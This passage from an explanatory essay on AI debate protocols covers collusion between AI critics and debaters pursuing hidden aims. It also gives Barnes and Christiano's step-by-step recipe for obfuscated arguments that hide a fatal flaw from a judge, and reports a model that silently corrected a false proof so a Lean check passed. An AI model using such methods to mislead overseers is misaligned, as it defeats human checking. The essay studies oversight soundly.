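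Some shared errors may come from the question. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 84 confident errors by a different kind of judging model. Three language models repeated the error in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with about 121 expected, possibly because the wording of the criteria led all the judges to the same wrong answer. A misleading chart in the transit plan could affect critics in the same way, even if they had nothing else in common.

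Human critics may be more useful for a forecast of passenger numbers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three AI models, while correlations between human forecasters are typically 0.1 to 0.3.

### Collusion and honest statements with another aim

A colluding critic recognises the flaw but has a reason not to mention it, and the rules can supply that reason. The weak-judges study instructed the proposer and critic in its programming debates that both could win if the solution was correct and the critic agreed with it. The judge decided whether the solution counted as correct. If developers trained models with those payoffs, both models would gain whenever they persuaded the judge to accept a wrong solution.

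Arguers can also pursue a hidden aim without saying anything false. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives an example in which a debater correctly argues that a bridge is unsafe, but chooses evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance caused the damage. Nobody asked about the cause. The verdict on the bridge is right, and no honest critic can reverse it. The argument would therefore pass both tests, although the judge may come away with a false belief about who was to blame. To detect this, someone would have to apply the tests to the question of blame as well.

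Holland and colleagues represent what the arguer wants as

Φ + λΨ

where Φ is success in the debate, Ψ is success at the other aim, and λ is how much the arguer cares about the other aim. If many honest arguments would win, the arguer can choose the one that gives the highest Ψ. The same applies to critics. A critic who works for a rival builder could report a real flaw in the plan and describe it in a way that makes her employer look like the natural replacement.

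A version of this has been proved for debates in which one side estimates a long series of probabilities and the other can challenge any estimate that is too far off. The first side can shift every estimate slightly in the same direction, by too little for the other to challenge successfully. Although each shift reveals almost nothing, many together can reveal a lot about a hidden subject.

Their partial remedy lets the opponent also challenge the average error over the last N estimates. Random errors tend to cancel out, so the limit on the average can shrink in proportion to 1/√N. With N = 100, it is a tenth of the limit for a single estimate. A debater with a persistent shift above a threshold of this kind wins at most one debate in 150, while one that makes no shift can still win at least three in five when its claim is true. However, the judge has more to check, and the remedy covers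 only steady shifts in numerical estimates, so it would not stop the debater in the bridge example. The work is theoretical, and nobody has yet shown how well the remedy works with real models.

### Safeguards and their limits

Zero-sum rewards discourage collusion, but they also reward a critic for any false objection that the judge believes. For this reason, the weak-judges study recommends allowing critics to agree, which brings back some of the risk of collusion. Zero-sum rewards also govern only Φ. If both arguers care about the same Ψ, they can still gain by cooperating.

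Several critics are better than one if they fail independently. If three independent critics were each as accurate as Claude Opus 4.6 in the earlier example, a solution that all three approved would have about a 9 per cent chance of being wrong, compared with 26 per cent for one critic. If the three always made the same mistakes, the chance would still be 26 per cent.

Critics have an advantage over voters, because a single critic who can demonstrate the flaw may be enough. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 per cent of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5 per cent correctly and at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent. The official would still have to recognise which critic was right, and extra critics raise more false objections. If three independent critics each rejected correct solutions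 as often as Qwen3.5-35B did, 42 per cent of correct solutions would draw an objection from at least one of them.

To estimate d, the city could plant flaws in some plans and count how many the critic finds. To estimate f, it would also need to include sound plans. Saunders and colleagues had people write deliberately misleading summaries and record the flaw they had hidden. Other people found the hidden flaw 27 per cent of the time unaided and 45 per cent of the time with a model's criticisms.

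The result may not carry over to flaws that nobody planted. McAleese and colleagues found that planted bugs were harder for people to spot, and more serious on average, than the natural bugs in their collection. But people had already caught those natural bugs, so they were probably easier to spot than the ones everybody had missed. Planted flaws can also be too easy to spot. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), an AI model inserted contradictions into research papers, and human raters found that 34 per cent of a sample did not fit the surrounding text. AI reviewers still did relatively poorly at finding the contradictions. A colluding critic could also report only the flaws it recognised as planted, which would make its measured d too high.

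The last safeguard is to let someone criticise the critic. This made little difference in the weak-judges study. Where debate helped, judges reached the same verdict with and without the later replies in 94 to 99 per cent of cases. These critics seldom invented flaws, so the proposer had little to correct, and replies might matter more against a critic trained to win. The second critic may also share the first one's mistake. *Refute-or-Promote* describes how more than 80 AI agents, including some assigned to attack the claim, unanimously agreed that the encryption software OpenSSL had a particular security flaw. A single practical test showed that the flaw did not exist. The city can also check some objections with a practical test, for example by counting the passengers on one existing line to see whether the plan's figure for it is twice the real number.

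## Arguments that are harder to refute than to make

An honest and able critic may know that the adviser is wrong and still be unable to say where. Suppose the critic has counted passengers on the city's existing lines, so she is sure that the forecast for the new ones is far too high. The forecast rests on 1,000 calculation steps. She has checked 200 without finding a mistake, and the adviser doesn't know where it is either. She can tell the official only that one of the steps must be wrong.

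An obfuscated argument is a long argument that both sides know reaches a false conclusion, but whose flaw neither can find with reasonable effort.

### The physics debates

Barnes and Christiano described the problem in *Debate update* in 2020, after running debates about physics questions between people who knew a lot of physics. The judges were online workers who had answered all five questions on a critical-reasoning test correctly but had got at least one easy physics question wrong. They could follow an argument but probably couldn't answer the debated questions themselves.

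By then the researchers had changed the rules to prevent several simpler tricks. Debaters who used vague words and chose a meaning later, for example, now faced cross-examination. A teammate who had read only the earlier part of the debate had to say what the words meant. But dishonest debaters could still often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, and as far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, this was possible for every physics question they were studying. They give roughly this recipe:

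1. Pick a claim that is probably true if your answer is right and about 50 per cent likely to be true if your answer is wrong.
2. Make sure that the claim would really support your answer if people assumed it was true.
3. Make sure that it sounds like something an honest debater would say.
4. Argue that the claim is true and that it implies your answer.
5. Repeat this many times.

A version in formal logic shows why the flaw is so hard to find. The adviser wants to show that an unsound plan is sound. She picks a statement that nobody can settle quickly, such as "most people near the route would leave their cars at home". She claims that the statement is true and that, if it is true, the plan is sound. In logic, "if A, then B" is false only when A is true and B is false, so exactly one of her claims is false. It is the first if most of these people would keep driving and the second otherwise.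 She then defends each claim in the same way, using another uncertain statement. Exactly one of the resulting four claims is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. After ten rounds she has 1,024 claims, only one of which is false.

Barnes and Christiano published examples of such arguments but no success rates. A reader asked whether other experts could find the flaws and was told that nobody had tested this systematically. The work therefore shows that people can build these arguments, but not how often a determined expert would fail to refute one.

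### A number that nobody can factor

A simple example is a debate about whether RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored, has any prime factors smaller than itself. Both debaters know that it does, because fast tests can show that a number is a product of smaller numbers without finding them.

The honest debater runs such a test and gives a short proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but an honest debater who always knew which one to dispute could use that knowledge to factor RSA-2048. In the earlier prime-counting game, Bob could trace Alice's mistake down to the number 15 because he could count the primes in each half of the range. The honest debater has no equivalent method here, so he can say only that one of the two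 claims must be wrong, and the dishonest debater can likewise say that one of the steps in the honest proof must be wrong.

Barnes and Christiano don't believe this example would defeat debate, because the two arguments look very different. The honest debater could explain that finding a mistake in a short proof is much easier than factoring an enormous number. Failing to find a mistake in the proof is some evidence that it has none, whereas failing to find a factor is hardly evidence that there isn't one. They think practical cases, such as their physics questions, can lack this visible difference.

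The example also shows that a critic doesn't always have to find the flaw. Under the final-verdict test, she may reply with a better account of the whole problem, so the fast test and its proof could be enough to reverse the verdict. Obfuscation succeeds when the critic's argument is also too long or too technical for the judge to check, which leaves the judge no good way to choose between the two arguments.

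### Why checking a few steps does not help

The official could check some of the adviser's 1,000 steps at random, but a small sample would probably miss a single hidden flaw. If one step is wrong and she checks 20, she has a 2 per cent chance of finding it. She would need to check 500 steps for an even chance and 950 for a 95 per cent chance. Spot checks work better on a careless argument with many errors. If 100 of the steps were wrong, 20 checks would find at least one of them about 88 per cent of the time.

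She also learns very little from finding nothing wrong. Suppose she initially thinks the argument is equally likely to have one flaw or none. After 20 checks that find no mistake, the chance of a flaw falls from 50 to 49.5 per cent.

To the person checking it, an honest argument of the same length would look almost the same as an obfuscated one. The adviser would say that every step was right, and a dishonest critic would insist that one was wrong without being able to say which. Every step she checked would be correct, but so are almost all the steps in an obfuscated argument.

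The honest arguments in the physics debates had this problem. Barnes and Christiano show two that already contained around 30 claims each when less than half of the argument had been written out. At the lowest level, the two sides' estimates of the chance that a claim was true differed by at most about four percentage points, 100 per cent against 96 per cent. This gap matters in a long argument, because 30 independent claims that each have a 96 per cent chance of being true have only a 29 per cent chance of all being true. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99 per cent confident about a claim, which the researchers thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

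A judge who rejects any argument that does not match how the speaker reached the conclusion may reject honest arguments too. An expert may have relied on intuition built up over hundreds of problems, which she has to replace with steps a layperson can follow. Barnes told Daniel Filan in an interview that debate works badly, or at least very inefficiently, for knowledge of the form "this rule of thumb worked on everything I've seen". To check such a claim in a debate, somebody would have to go back through all the examples.

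### Writing out the whole argument

One solution is for the arguer to write out every step. The critic can then evaluate them all, and the judge checks only the step the critic disputes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this doubly-efficient debate because both the honest side and the judge can work efficiently.

In one example, an AI model reviews studies on whether caffeine helps students learn and must leave out those with clear flaws in their methods. Whether a flaw is clear is a matter of judgement, so the model estimates how likely a person would be to say that a given study has one, for instance 75 per cent. A second model can dispute any estimate. Human raters then judge the disputed study, and the first model wins if the share who see a clear flaw is close enough to 75 per cent.

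Small errors in such estimates could add up over a long argument. The theorem therefore uses a number K to limit how sensitive the result is to human answers. If the probability of each answer shifts by at most one percentage point, the probability of the final result shifts by at most K points. The number of questions the raters must answer grows with K². If K is 1,000 and the argument has a million steps, asking the raters saves no work over checking every step.

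The other limitation is that the written argument can be far too long. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post about this work, points out that an AI model may have learned efficient shortcuts during training. An argument that can't use these shortcuts might need as many steps as there were items in the model's training data.

The debaters could save work by expanding only the step in dispute. If an argument has 1,000 steps and each expands into 1,000 smaller ones, they would write 2,000 steps instead of a million. But the critic then has to know which of the first 1,000 steps to dispute. A dishonest debater can choose steps that neither side knows how to evaluate, so obfuscation is still possible.

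*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* suggests letting the critic test whether the arguer can solve the kind of problem her argument relies on. In the RSA-2048 debate, for example, the critic could multiply two large primes of her own and ask the arguer where the factors of the product lie. If the arguer can't tell, she has no good basis for her claims about RSA-2048. According to the post, this works in some cases but not others.

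### Asking the critic for probabilities

In 2025 Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed prover-estimator debate, in which the critic does not have to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, estimates how likely each is to be true. Alice then picks one and says whether Bob's estimate is too low or too high. They repeat this with the claim she picked until they reach one that a person can judge.

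In the simplest case, a person judges the claim that Alice picks straight away. If she said that Bob's estimate was too low, her reward is

reward = t − p

where p is Bob's estimate and t is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. If she said the estimate was too high, the sign is reversed.

Suppose Alice makes ten claims to Bob, one of which is false, and neither of them knows which. Bob gives each claim a 90 per cent chance of being true. If Alice picks one and says his estimate is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so on average she gains nothing. She would do no better by saying it was too high, so she can't gain from a flaw that neither of them can locate.

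Bob can use the same answer to defeat an honest Alice unfairly. Suppose all ten claims are true, but Bob says that exactly one is false and he doesn't know which. This lets him assign the conclusion a probability of zero and each claim a probability of 90 per cent. He is completely wrong about the conclusion but only ten percentage points off on any claim Alice could pick, so he loses little when that claim is proved true.

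For this reason, Alice's argument has to be stable. It is ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in the probabilities of the smaller claims can change the probability of the conclusion by at most ρ × ε. When all ten claims have to be true, errors of ten points in each can change the conclusion by 100 points, so ρ is 10. An argument supported by many separate pieces of evidence can have a much smaller ρ. The rewards grow by a factor of ρ each round, so that when Bob is caught in a false estimate, his loss outweighs his earlier gains.

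If Alice is honest, has a stable argument and knows whether each of her smaller claims is true, she can secure a positive average reward against any Bob. If she often answers wrongly, Bob has a strategy that lowers her average reward, even when her argument is unstable. Bob needs more computing power than Alice, and the proven limit on how much more includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of claims in each round. This factor is 64 for two claims and about a billion for ten.

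The proof shows only that such a strategy exists. Constructing it would require already knowing the right answers, so training would have to find it some other way. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* points out that a winning strategy may exist even if no one can find it.

When the researchers announced the protocol, one reader objected that it did not solve the original problem of telling honest long arguments from obfuscated ones. People could always have protected themselves by rejecting any argument that might be obfuscated. The reader also noted that stability excludes every argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be correct.

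Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that their protocol cannot distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones, so it rejects both. They reply that we should be suspicious of any argument that depends very precisely on many imprecise human judgements. They suggest that debaters could write proofs that a computer can check for mathematics, and use debate for everything else.

The objection seems right about long chains of reasoning. But the protocol can accept a stable argument that is too long for the judge to read, so it doesn't simply reject everything suspicious. The original proof was itself a long argument with a hidden flaw, because the first version of the paper defined stability incorrectly. Three researchers who later became co-authors found and fixed the error.

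### Arguments that one mistake cannot overturn

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* covers the same class of problems with simpler rules. Alice again divides her claim into smaller ones and says which are true. Bob can win at once by showing that her conclusion depends too heavily on a few of them. Otherwise he picks one of the smaller claims at random, so he never has to know which is false. They repeat the process with that claim until a person judges the last one.

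The paper's main example is a claim that is true if most published studies support it. Suppose the claim is false, but Alice says that two thirds of the studies support it. At most half really do, so she misreported at least one sixth of all the studies. If Bob checks one study at random from those she listed as supporting the claim, his chance of finding a lie is at least 1/6 divided by 2/3, which is 1/4.

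If Alice says that 50 of 99 studies support the claim, a single lie is enough to create the majority. If Bob checks one of those 50 at random, he has a 1 in 50 chance of finding the lie, and he must check all 50 to be sure. The table gives the results for other majorities among 99 studies.

| Studies said to support the claim | Fewest lies if the claim is false | Chance that one check finds a lie | Sensitivity ρ |
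|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 50 | 51% | 2.0 |
| 75 | 26 | 35% | 2.9 |
| 66 | 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 55 | 6 | 11% | 9.2 |
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 50 |

Here ρ is one divided by the chance that a single check finds a lie. The general definition also covers arguments in which some claims matter more than others. We give each smaller claim a weight of zero or more, so that the weights in any set of errors that would reverse the conclusion add up to at least 1. The sensitivity ρ is the smallest possible total of all the weights. If 17 of 66 supporting studies must be wrong to reverse the result, each study gets a weight of 1/17, and ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. If all 1,000 steps of the adviser's forecast must be right, each step gets a weight of 1, and ρ is 1,000.

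Bob picks each claim with a probability proportional to its weight. If the conclusion is false, he has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false claim. In a debate with d levels, he has to pick a false claim d times in a row, so his chance of exposing Alice is at least 1/ρᵈ. The number of debates needed to catch her reliably is proportional to ρᵈ, multiplied by a much smaller factor that depends on how certain the judge wants to be.

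With ρ = 4 and five levels, ρᵈ is 1,024, and repeating the debate about 3,100 times gives Bob at least a 95 per cent chance of exposing a false claim. With ρ = 50, ρᵈ is about 312 million. If each claim divides into 99 smaller ones, a full search would cover about 9.5 billion claims at the lowest level. Low sensitivity therefore saves a great deal of work, although 3,100 debates are still a lot for one decision.

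The paper also proves that no other method can do much better for the same argument. If every step of the argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ, then a checker who wants to be right with probability 1 − ε, whether the conclusion is true or false, must ask at least

(1 − 2ε)ρᵈ

questions about individual claims. With ρ = 4, five levels and 90 per cent reliability, that is about 819 questions. The proof works by showing that, for any checker who asks fewer, there is a set of errors that reverses the conclusion and that the checker will probably miss. This holds even if Bob is honest, helps the judge and can see the whole argument.

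The limit assumes that the lowest-level questions are all different and that the checker can learn about human judgement only by asking questions. Faster methods might exist if we could examine and use the structure of human judgement, but the researchers think it implausible that the standard mathematical techniques would carry over.

*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops methods that need only one arguer. According to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, these methods work if the result would stay the same despite errors in a small fraction of the human answers, or if those answers have a particular algebraic structure. The first condition again excludes arguments that a single mistake could overturn.

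### How hard the critic has to look

Under the definition, an argument is misleading if a competent critic could expose it. With unlimited effort, the critic in the transit example could certainly find the faulty step, but with a week and one computer she might not. When effort is limited, the result also depends on whether the critic must find the flaw or the adviser must show that her argument doesn't depend on every step being right. The table shows how three arguments are classified under each rule, assuming that the official judges individual steps correctly.

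| Rule | False conclusion, one hidden flaw | True conclusion, every step essential | True conclusion, plenty of separate support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited effort | Misleading | Not misleading | Not misleading |
| Limited effort, critic must find the flaw | Not misleading | Not misleading | Not misleading |
| Limited effort, arguer must show that a few mistakes would not matter | Misleading | Misleading | Not misleading |

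Allowing the critic unlimited effort gives the right result in all three cases, but nobody can apply that rule. We could call the forecast misleading only if we already knew it contained a flaw, and the definition was supposed to work without our knowing that. Unlimited effort also gives the critic time to find a trick that would fool a real official whatever the reply, and a sound argument would then count as misleading. The PSPACE theorem avoids this problem by assuming a judge who never makes a mistake.

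The obfuscated argument passes if the critic must find the flaw with limited effort. This is the wrong result, and giving both sides equal time doesn't fix it, because the adviser could build the argument much faster than anyone could search it for the flaw. For a problem like factoring RSA-2048, giving the critic any practical multiple of the adviser's time still wouldn't be enough.

Requiring the adviser to show that a few mistakes would not matter rules out the obfuscated argument, but it also rules out an honest proof in which every step is essential. Within the limits of the theorem, a cleverer form of debate would not avoid this tradeoff, because no checker with a budget well below ρᵈ questions can reliably tell the honest argument from the dishonest one.

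Allowing the verdict "undetermined" makes the choice less harsh. After a full exchange within the budget, the official would say "undetermined" about both long arguments. Each would count as misleading if it had left her sure that the plan was sound. That seems fair even to the honest adviser, because the official could not check the argument and so had no good reason to be sure. The adviser could avoid misleading the official by saying how many of the 1,000 steps someone else had checked.

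The city would still have to decide what to do when the verdict is "undetermined". If building an unsound system would waste billions, it makes sense to put the burden of proof on the adviser. For a six-month trial of a new bus route, the city might go ahead unless the critic can find a specific flaw.

### Many quick claims

In everyday arguments, the critic can usually find any given mistake but does not have time to find them all. If the adviser makes 20 claims and each takes an hour to check, a critic with an hour for her reply may fail to reverse the verdict even if most of the claims are false.

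Spot checks work much better against a speaker who doesn't care about accuracy, because such a speaker is likely to get many things wrong. If 12 of 20 claims are false, checking three at random will find at least one false claim 95 per cent of the time. If only one is false, the chance is 15 per cent.

The adviser can drop any claim that the critic refutes and point to the other 19. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Alice can't do this, because she loses the whole debate if the claim Bob picks is false. The official could similarly have the critic draw claims at random and tell the adviser beforehand that her whole case depends on them.

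With a single draw, an honest adviser with one false claim in 20 would lose one time in 20. To avoid this, the official could draw three claims and reject the case only if at least two are false. An adviser with one false claim would then never lose, while an adviser with 12 would lose about two thirds of the time.

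## False proofs and fraudulent research that stood for years

The official has to decide about the transit plan within days, so a critic who needs longer can't help her. In science, people can criticise a published proof or experiment for as long as anyone cares about it, and rivals often have good reasons to look for mistakes. Even so, some false proofs and faked findings have lasted for decades.

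### Kempe's proof and Heawood's map

In 1852 Francis Guthrie conjectured that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions share a colour. Alfred Kempe, a London barrister and mathematician, published a proof in the *American Journal of Mathematics* in 1879. It stood until 1890, when Percy Heawood, a lecturer at Durham, showed that it was wrong.

Kempe's method relies on the fact that every map has a region with at most five neighbours. He left that region blank and coloured the rest. If its neighbours used only three colours, the blank region got the fourth. If they used all four, he freed one by swapping two colours, such as red and green, throughout a connected patch of regions with those colours. A single swap of this kind never gives two neighbours the same colour. When five neighbours used all four colours, he sometimes needed two swaps, each safe alone.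 Heawood drew a map of 25 regions on which the first swap breaks the chain of regions that made the second one safe, so after both swaps two neighbouring regions have the same colour.

Heawood exposed the flaw in Kempe's proof using only a well-chosen drawing and Kempe's paper, which had been available to readers since 1879. Kempe accepted the criticism and told the London Mathematical Society that he could not repair the proof.

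Heawood's map can be coloured with four colours by other means, so he refuted the argument but not its conclusion. The question stayed open until 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken reduced it to a finite number of cases and had a computer check them. Shurui Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, mentions the long debate that followed about whether a proof too long for any human to check is a proof.

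Under the final-verdict test, Kempe's paper was misleading in 1890 but has not been since 1976. A reader convinced by the paper would say that the four-colour claim is true, but in 1890 a full exchange would have ended in "undetermined". Since 1976 a defender has been able to replace Kempe's argument with Appel and Haken's and restore the verdict "true", although the mistake is still in the paper. Under a test on reasons, the paper is misleading in both years, because nobody can defend the double swap.

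### A counterexample that its target did not accept

In 1991 Mikhail Kapranov and Vladimir Voevodsky published a theorem about topology, the study of shapes that may be stretched but not torn. They claimed that a fairly simple kind of algebraic structure could describe every such shape. In October 1998 Carlos Simpson posted a paper showing that these structures cannot fully describe even the surface of a ball.

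Voevodsky, who won a Fields Medal in 2002, told the story in *The Origins and Motivations of Univalent Foundations*, an essay the Institute for Advanced Study published in 2014. He and Kapranov had already considered a similar objection and convinced each other that it did not apply. He remained sure they were right until the autumn of 2013. By then the theorem had been in print for 22 years and the counterexample public for 15.

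He gives two reasons for the delay. Simpson had not shown where the original proof went wrong, so the mistake could have been in Simpson's counterexample instead. Mathematicians also rely on reputation when they decide what to check. Simpson's paper raised enough doubt that other researchers did not use the theorem, but none of them challenged its authors.

Simpson's criticism changed some readers' verdicts but not Voevodsky's. If we judged only by whether Simpson's paper reversed Voevodsky's verdict, we would have to say until 2013 that the proof had not misled him. The one-reply test depends instead on whether some reply would have reversed it. A reply that identified the faulty step might have done so in 1998, so the failure of one correct criticism to persuade him does not show that the argument was sound.

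The case also shows when a judge should move to "undetermined". The theorem and the counterexample could not both be right, so a reader who could find no mistake in either had no good reason to stay sure of the theorem. The two authors thought they had an answer to the objection, but they had tested it only on each other. The dispute resembles an obfuscated argument in that the critic knew the conclusion was false but could not say which step had failed.

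Another paper by Voevodsky shows that a large readership is weak evidence that a proof is correct. Several groups studied it in seminars from 1993 onwards without noticing that a key lemma was wrong. Voevodsky found the mistake in 1999–2000, while he was lecturing on the material and the mathematician Pierre Deligne was checking every step. He concluded that people seldom check a technical argument in detail if they trust its author and it looks like arguments they know to be correct. He later devoted much of his work to making computer proof-checking practical.

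### Bones in a museum

On 18 December 1912 Charles Dawson, a solicitor and amateur collector, and Arthur Smith Woodward of the British Museum (Natural History) told the Geological Society of London that they had found a new human ancestor. Their evidence was pieces of a human-looking skull and an ape-like jaw, which they said came from the same gravel pit at Piltdown in Sussex. Somebody, probably Dawson, had taken a human skull and an ape's jaw, stained the bones, filed down the teeth and planted them in the pit.

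Within a year, in a 1913 article in *Nature*, the anatomist David Waterston correctly argued that the jaw belonged to an ape. But he didn't suspect a forgery, and defenders could reply that an ape's jaw was unlikely to lie beside a human skull by chance. In 1917 Woodward won over some doubters by announcing similar remains that Dawson had reported from a second site.

In the 1940s Kenneth Oakley developed a way to compare the ages of bones by measuring how much fluorine they had absorbed from the ground. In 1949 the method showed that the Piltdown remains were far too recent to belong to the ancestor Woodward had described. Joseph Weiner then suspected a forgery, and in November 1953 he, Oakley and Wilfrid Le Gros Clark published the evidence, almost 41 years after the original announcement.

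Critics needed the original bones to expose the Piltdown Man fraud. The museum usually gave visiting researchers plaster casts, which reproduced the shape of the jaw but could not be tested for fluorine and did not show the staining. However, the file marks on the original teeth had been visible under a microscope since 1912 to anyone who thought to look for them.

### Copied noise and altered bands

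In 2000 and 2001 Jan Hendrik Schön, a physicist at Bell Labs, reported remarkable results, including a transistor built from a single layer of molecules. Other laboratories failed to reproduce his work, but that could have been because he had better samples or more skill. In spring 2002, physicists including Lydia Sohn and Paul McEuen noticed that graphs in different papers had identical noise. Random noise should differ between measurements, so at least one of the graphs could not show what its caption claimed.

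In September 2002, a committee appointed by Bell Labs and led by Malcolm Beasley of Stanford reported misconduct in 16 of the 24 allegations it examined. Schön had kept no proper laboratory notebooks, had deleted most of his original data files, and could not supply a working device. His co-authors had not witnessed the most important measurements. The published graphs had given critics enough evidence to raise the alarm, but the committee needed to question Schön and ask for his records to settle the matter.

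In March 2006, Sylvain Lesné, Karen Ashe and colleagues at the University of Minnesota reported in *Nature* that a particular form of the protein amyloid-beta impaired memory in rats. Their evidence included images in which proteins appear as dark bands. Matthew Schrag, a neurologist at Vanderbilt University, later found signs that someone had altered some of these images, and *Science* published an investigation in July 2022. The paper was retracted in June 2024, more than 18 years after it appeared. The retraction notice described splicing, duplication and the use of an eraser tool.

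Lesné did not agree to the retraction, and Ashe has continued to defend the paper's conclusions. Schrag had worked from published images and said that proving misconduct would require the originals. The altered images remove a reason for believing the paper's claim, as Heawood removed the reason for believing Kempe's, but they don't show that the protein is harmless.

### What was on the page

The table sets out what each critic used and how long it had been within a critic's reach.

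| Case | Time before exposure | What the critics used | Who could have used it earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kempe | 11 years | The paper and a map | Any reader, from 1879 |
| Kapranov and Voevodsky | 7 years, or 22 until Voevodsky agreed | The theorem and a counterexample | Any specialist, from 1991 |
| Piltdown | 41 years | The original bones, a microscope and chemical tests | Anyone with the bones, for the file marks; nobody before the 1940s, for Oakley's tests |
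| Schön | About two years | Published graphs, then an inquiry | Any reader of both papers, for the graphs |
| Lesné and colleagues | 16 years, or 18 until retraction | Published images | Any reader, from 2006 |

A proof's whole argument is on the page, so Kempe's critics could see everything he could, and they still missed the mistake. Either they had the same blind spot as he did, or they trusted him and read quickly.

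Fraudulent research usually survives because readers do not know what really happened in the laboratory and cannot compare the paper with the data behind it. A critic with equal access to Schön's files would have found at once that there were almost none. But lack of access does not explain everything, because Schön and whoever altered the amyloid images left traces in print that readers could have noticed on the day of publication. In the amyloid case, 16 years passed before the concerns became widely known.

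If the transit forecast may contain an arithmetic mistake, the official should have someone recalculate it step by step. If the adviser may have invented the passenger counts behind it, checking the arithmetic won't help, and she should ask for the original count sheets or send somebody to count passengers.

### How long retractions take

Lesné's paper lasted much longer than most retracted papers. *Why Has the Number of Scientific Retractions Increased?* (Steen, Casadevall and Fang, 2013) examined 2,047 retracted articles in biomedicine and the life sciences and found an average of 33 months between publication and retraction. The average was 50 months for articles published in 2002 or earlier and 24 months for later ones.

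Journals may have become faster at retracting articles, but the method exaggerates any improvement. The researchers collected their data in 2012, so the data include an article from 2008 only if a journal retracted it within four years.

The averages also leave out every false article that nobody has exposed, so they don't show how long a false claim typically lasts. They combine the time critics take to find a problem with the time authors and journals take to act on it. In the amyloid case, that second stage took almost two years after the *Science* investigation.

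Mathematicians often correct a false proof by publishing another paper, as Heawood and Simpson did, so we can infer little about mathematics from these figures. Long delays do occur there, though. Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2022) lists a mathematician who withdrew a preprint 24 years after first submitting it.

### 722 manuscripts in one day

Kempe's readers had one new proof of the four-colour theorem to check, whereas on 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased AI model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the manuscripts form 372 families of related results and came from about 4,000 problems that OpenAI had given the model. Most results took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing.

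Many of the results come with a proof in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that, according to the repository, about 42 per cent of the main results have such a proof. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that an OpenAI representative said about half the results were published without full verification. The two figures may measure different things.

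OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, a day after releasing 722. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) lists repaired proofs, corrected claims and clearer assumptions among the changes. Fakti reports that OpenAI said an internal audit found the problems, while Infobae's November article credits outside experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals.

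Liu reports that OSVerify, an AI checker his group built, has since found mistakes in each of 11 OpenAI preprints. People can often repair such mistakes without changing the conclusion, so the theorems may still be true. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects errors, some possibly serious, in the proofs that no computer has checked.

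Soon after the release, thezvi argued in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model must be good at checking its own work, because many mathematicians would love to find a mistake and would otherwise have found many more. That argument would be stronger if those mathematicians had read the manuscripts. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his own field and thought seven were relevant. Another mathematician found just going through the abstracts overwhelming.

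We can use the earlier formula for a critic's silence to see how much it matters whether anyone has read a proof carefully. Suppose one in five proofs has a serious error before anyone checks it, and a careful reader would notice the error half the time and never object to a sound proof. If a careful reader has checked only one proof in ten, a proof that has drawn no objection still has a 19 per cent chance of containing a serious error. If a careful reader had checked every proof, the chance would be 11 per cent.

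### What a computer-checked proof shows

When Lean accepts a proof, the Lean statement follows from the axioms, assuming the small checking program works properly. A critic no longer has to search thousands of steps for a flaw, but she still has to check that the Lean statement means the same as the statement in the paper.

Translating theorems into formal language correctly is harder than it sounds. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes how researchers translated theorems from 50 papers into Lean by hand and reviewed the results. Later audits by AI models found that 11 of the 50 translations were wrong. A larger collection of 3,604 formal statements has had 511 corrections of this kind.

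A successful check also doesn't show that the proof written in English is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give a small example. The claim is that

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x is at least −1. This is true, because p(x) = (x − 1)²(x + 1). They gave an AI model a false proof that used (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead and asked for a Lean version. At x = 0 the two expressions give 1 and −1, so the proof could not be right. The model quietly used the correct factors, and Lean accepted the result. Somebody who saw only that acceptance might think that the original proof had passed.

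Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences between the paper and the Lean code for OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids, released in September. One estimate in the paper requires four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version requires five and so proves something weaker. Another estimate has a different bound and a different argument in Lean. They claim only that the Lean code does not verify the paper, not that the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks that the code contains a solution, and OpenAI says that its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

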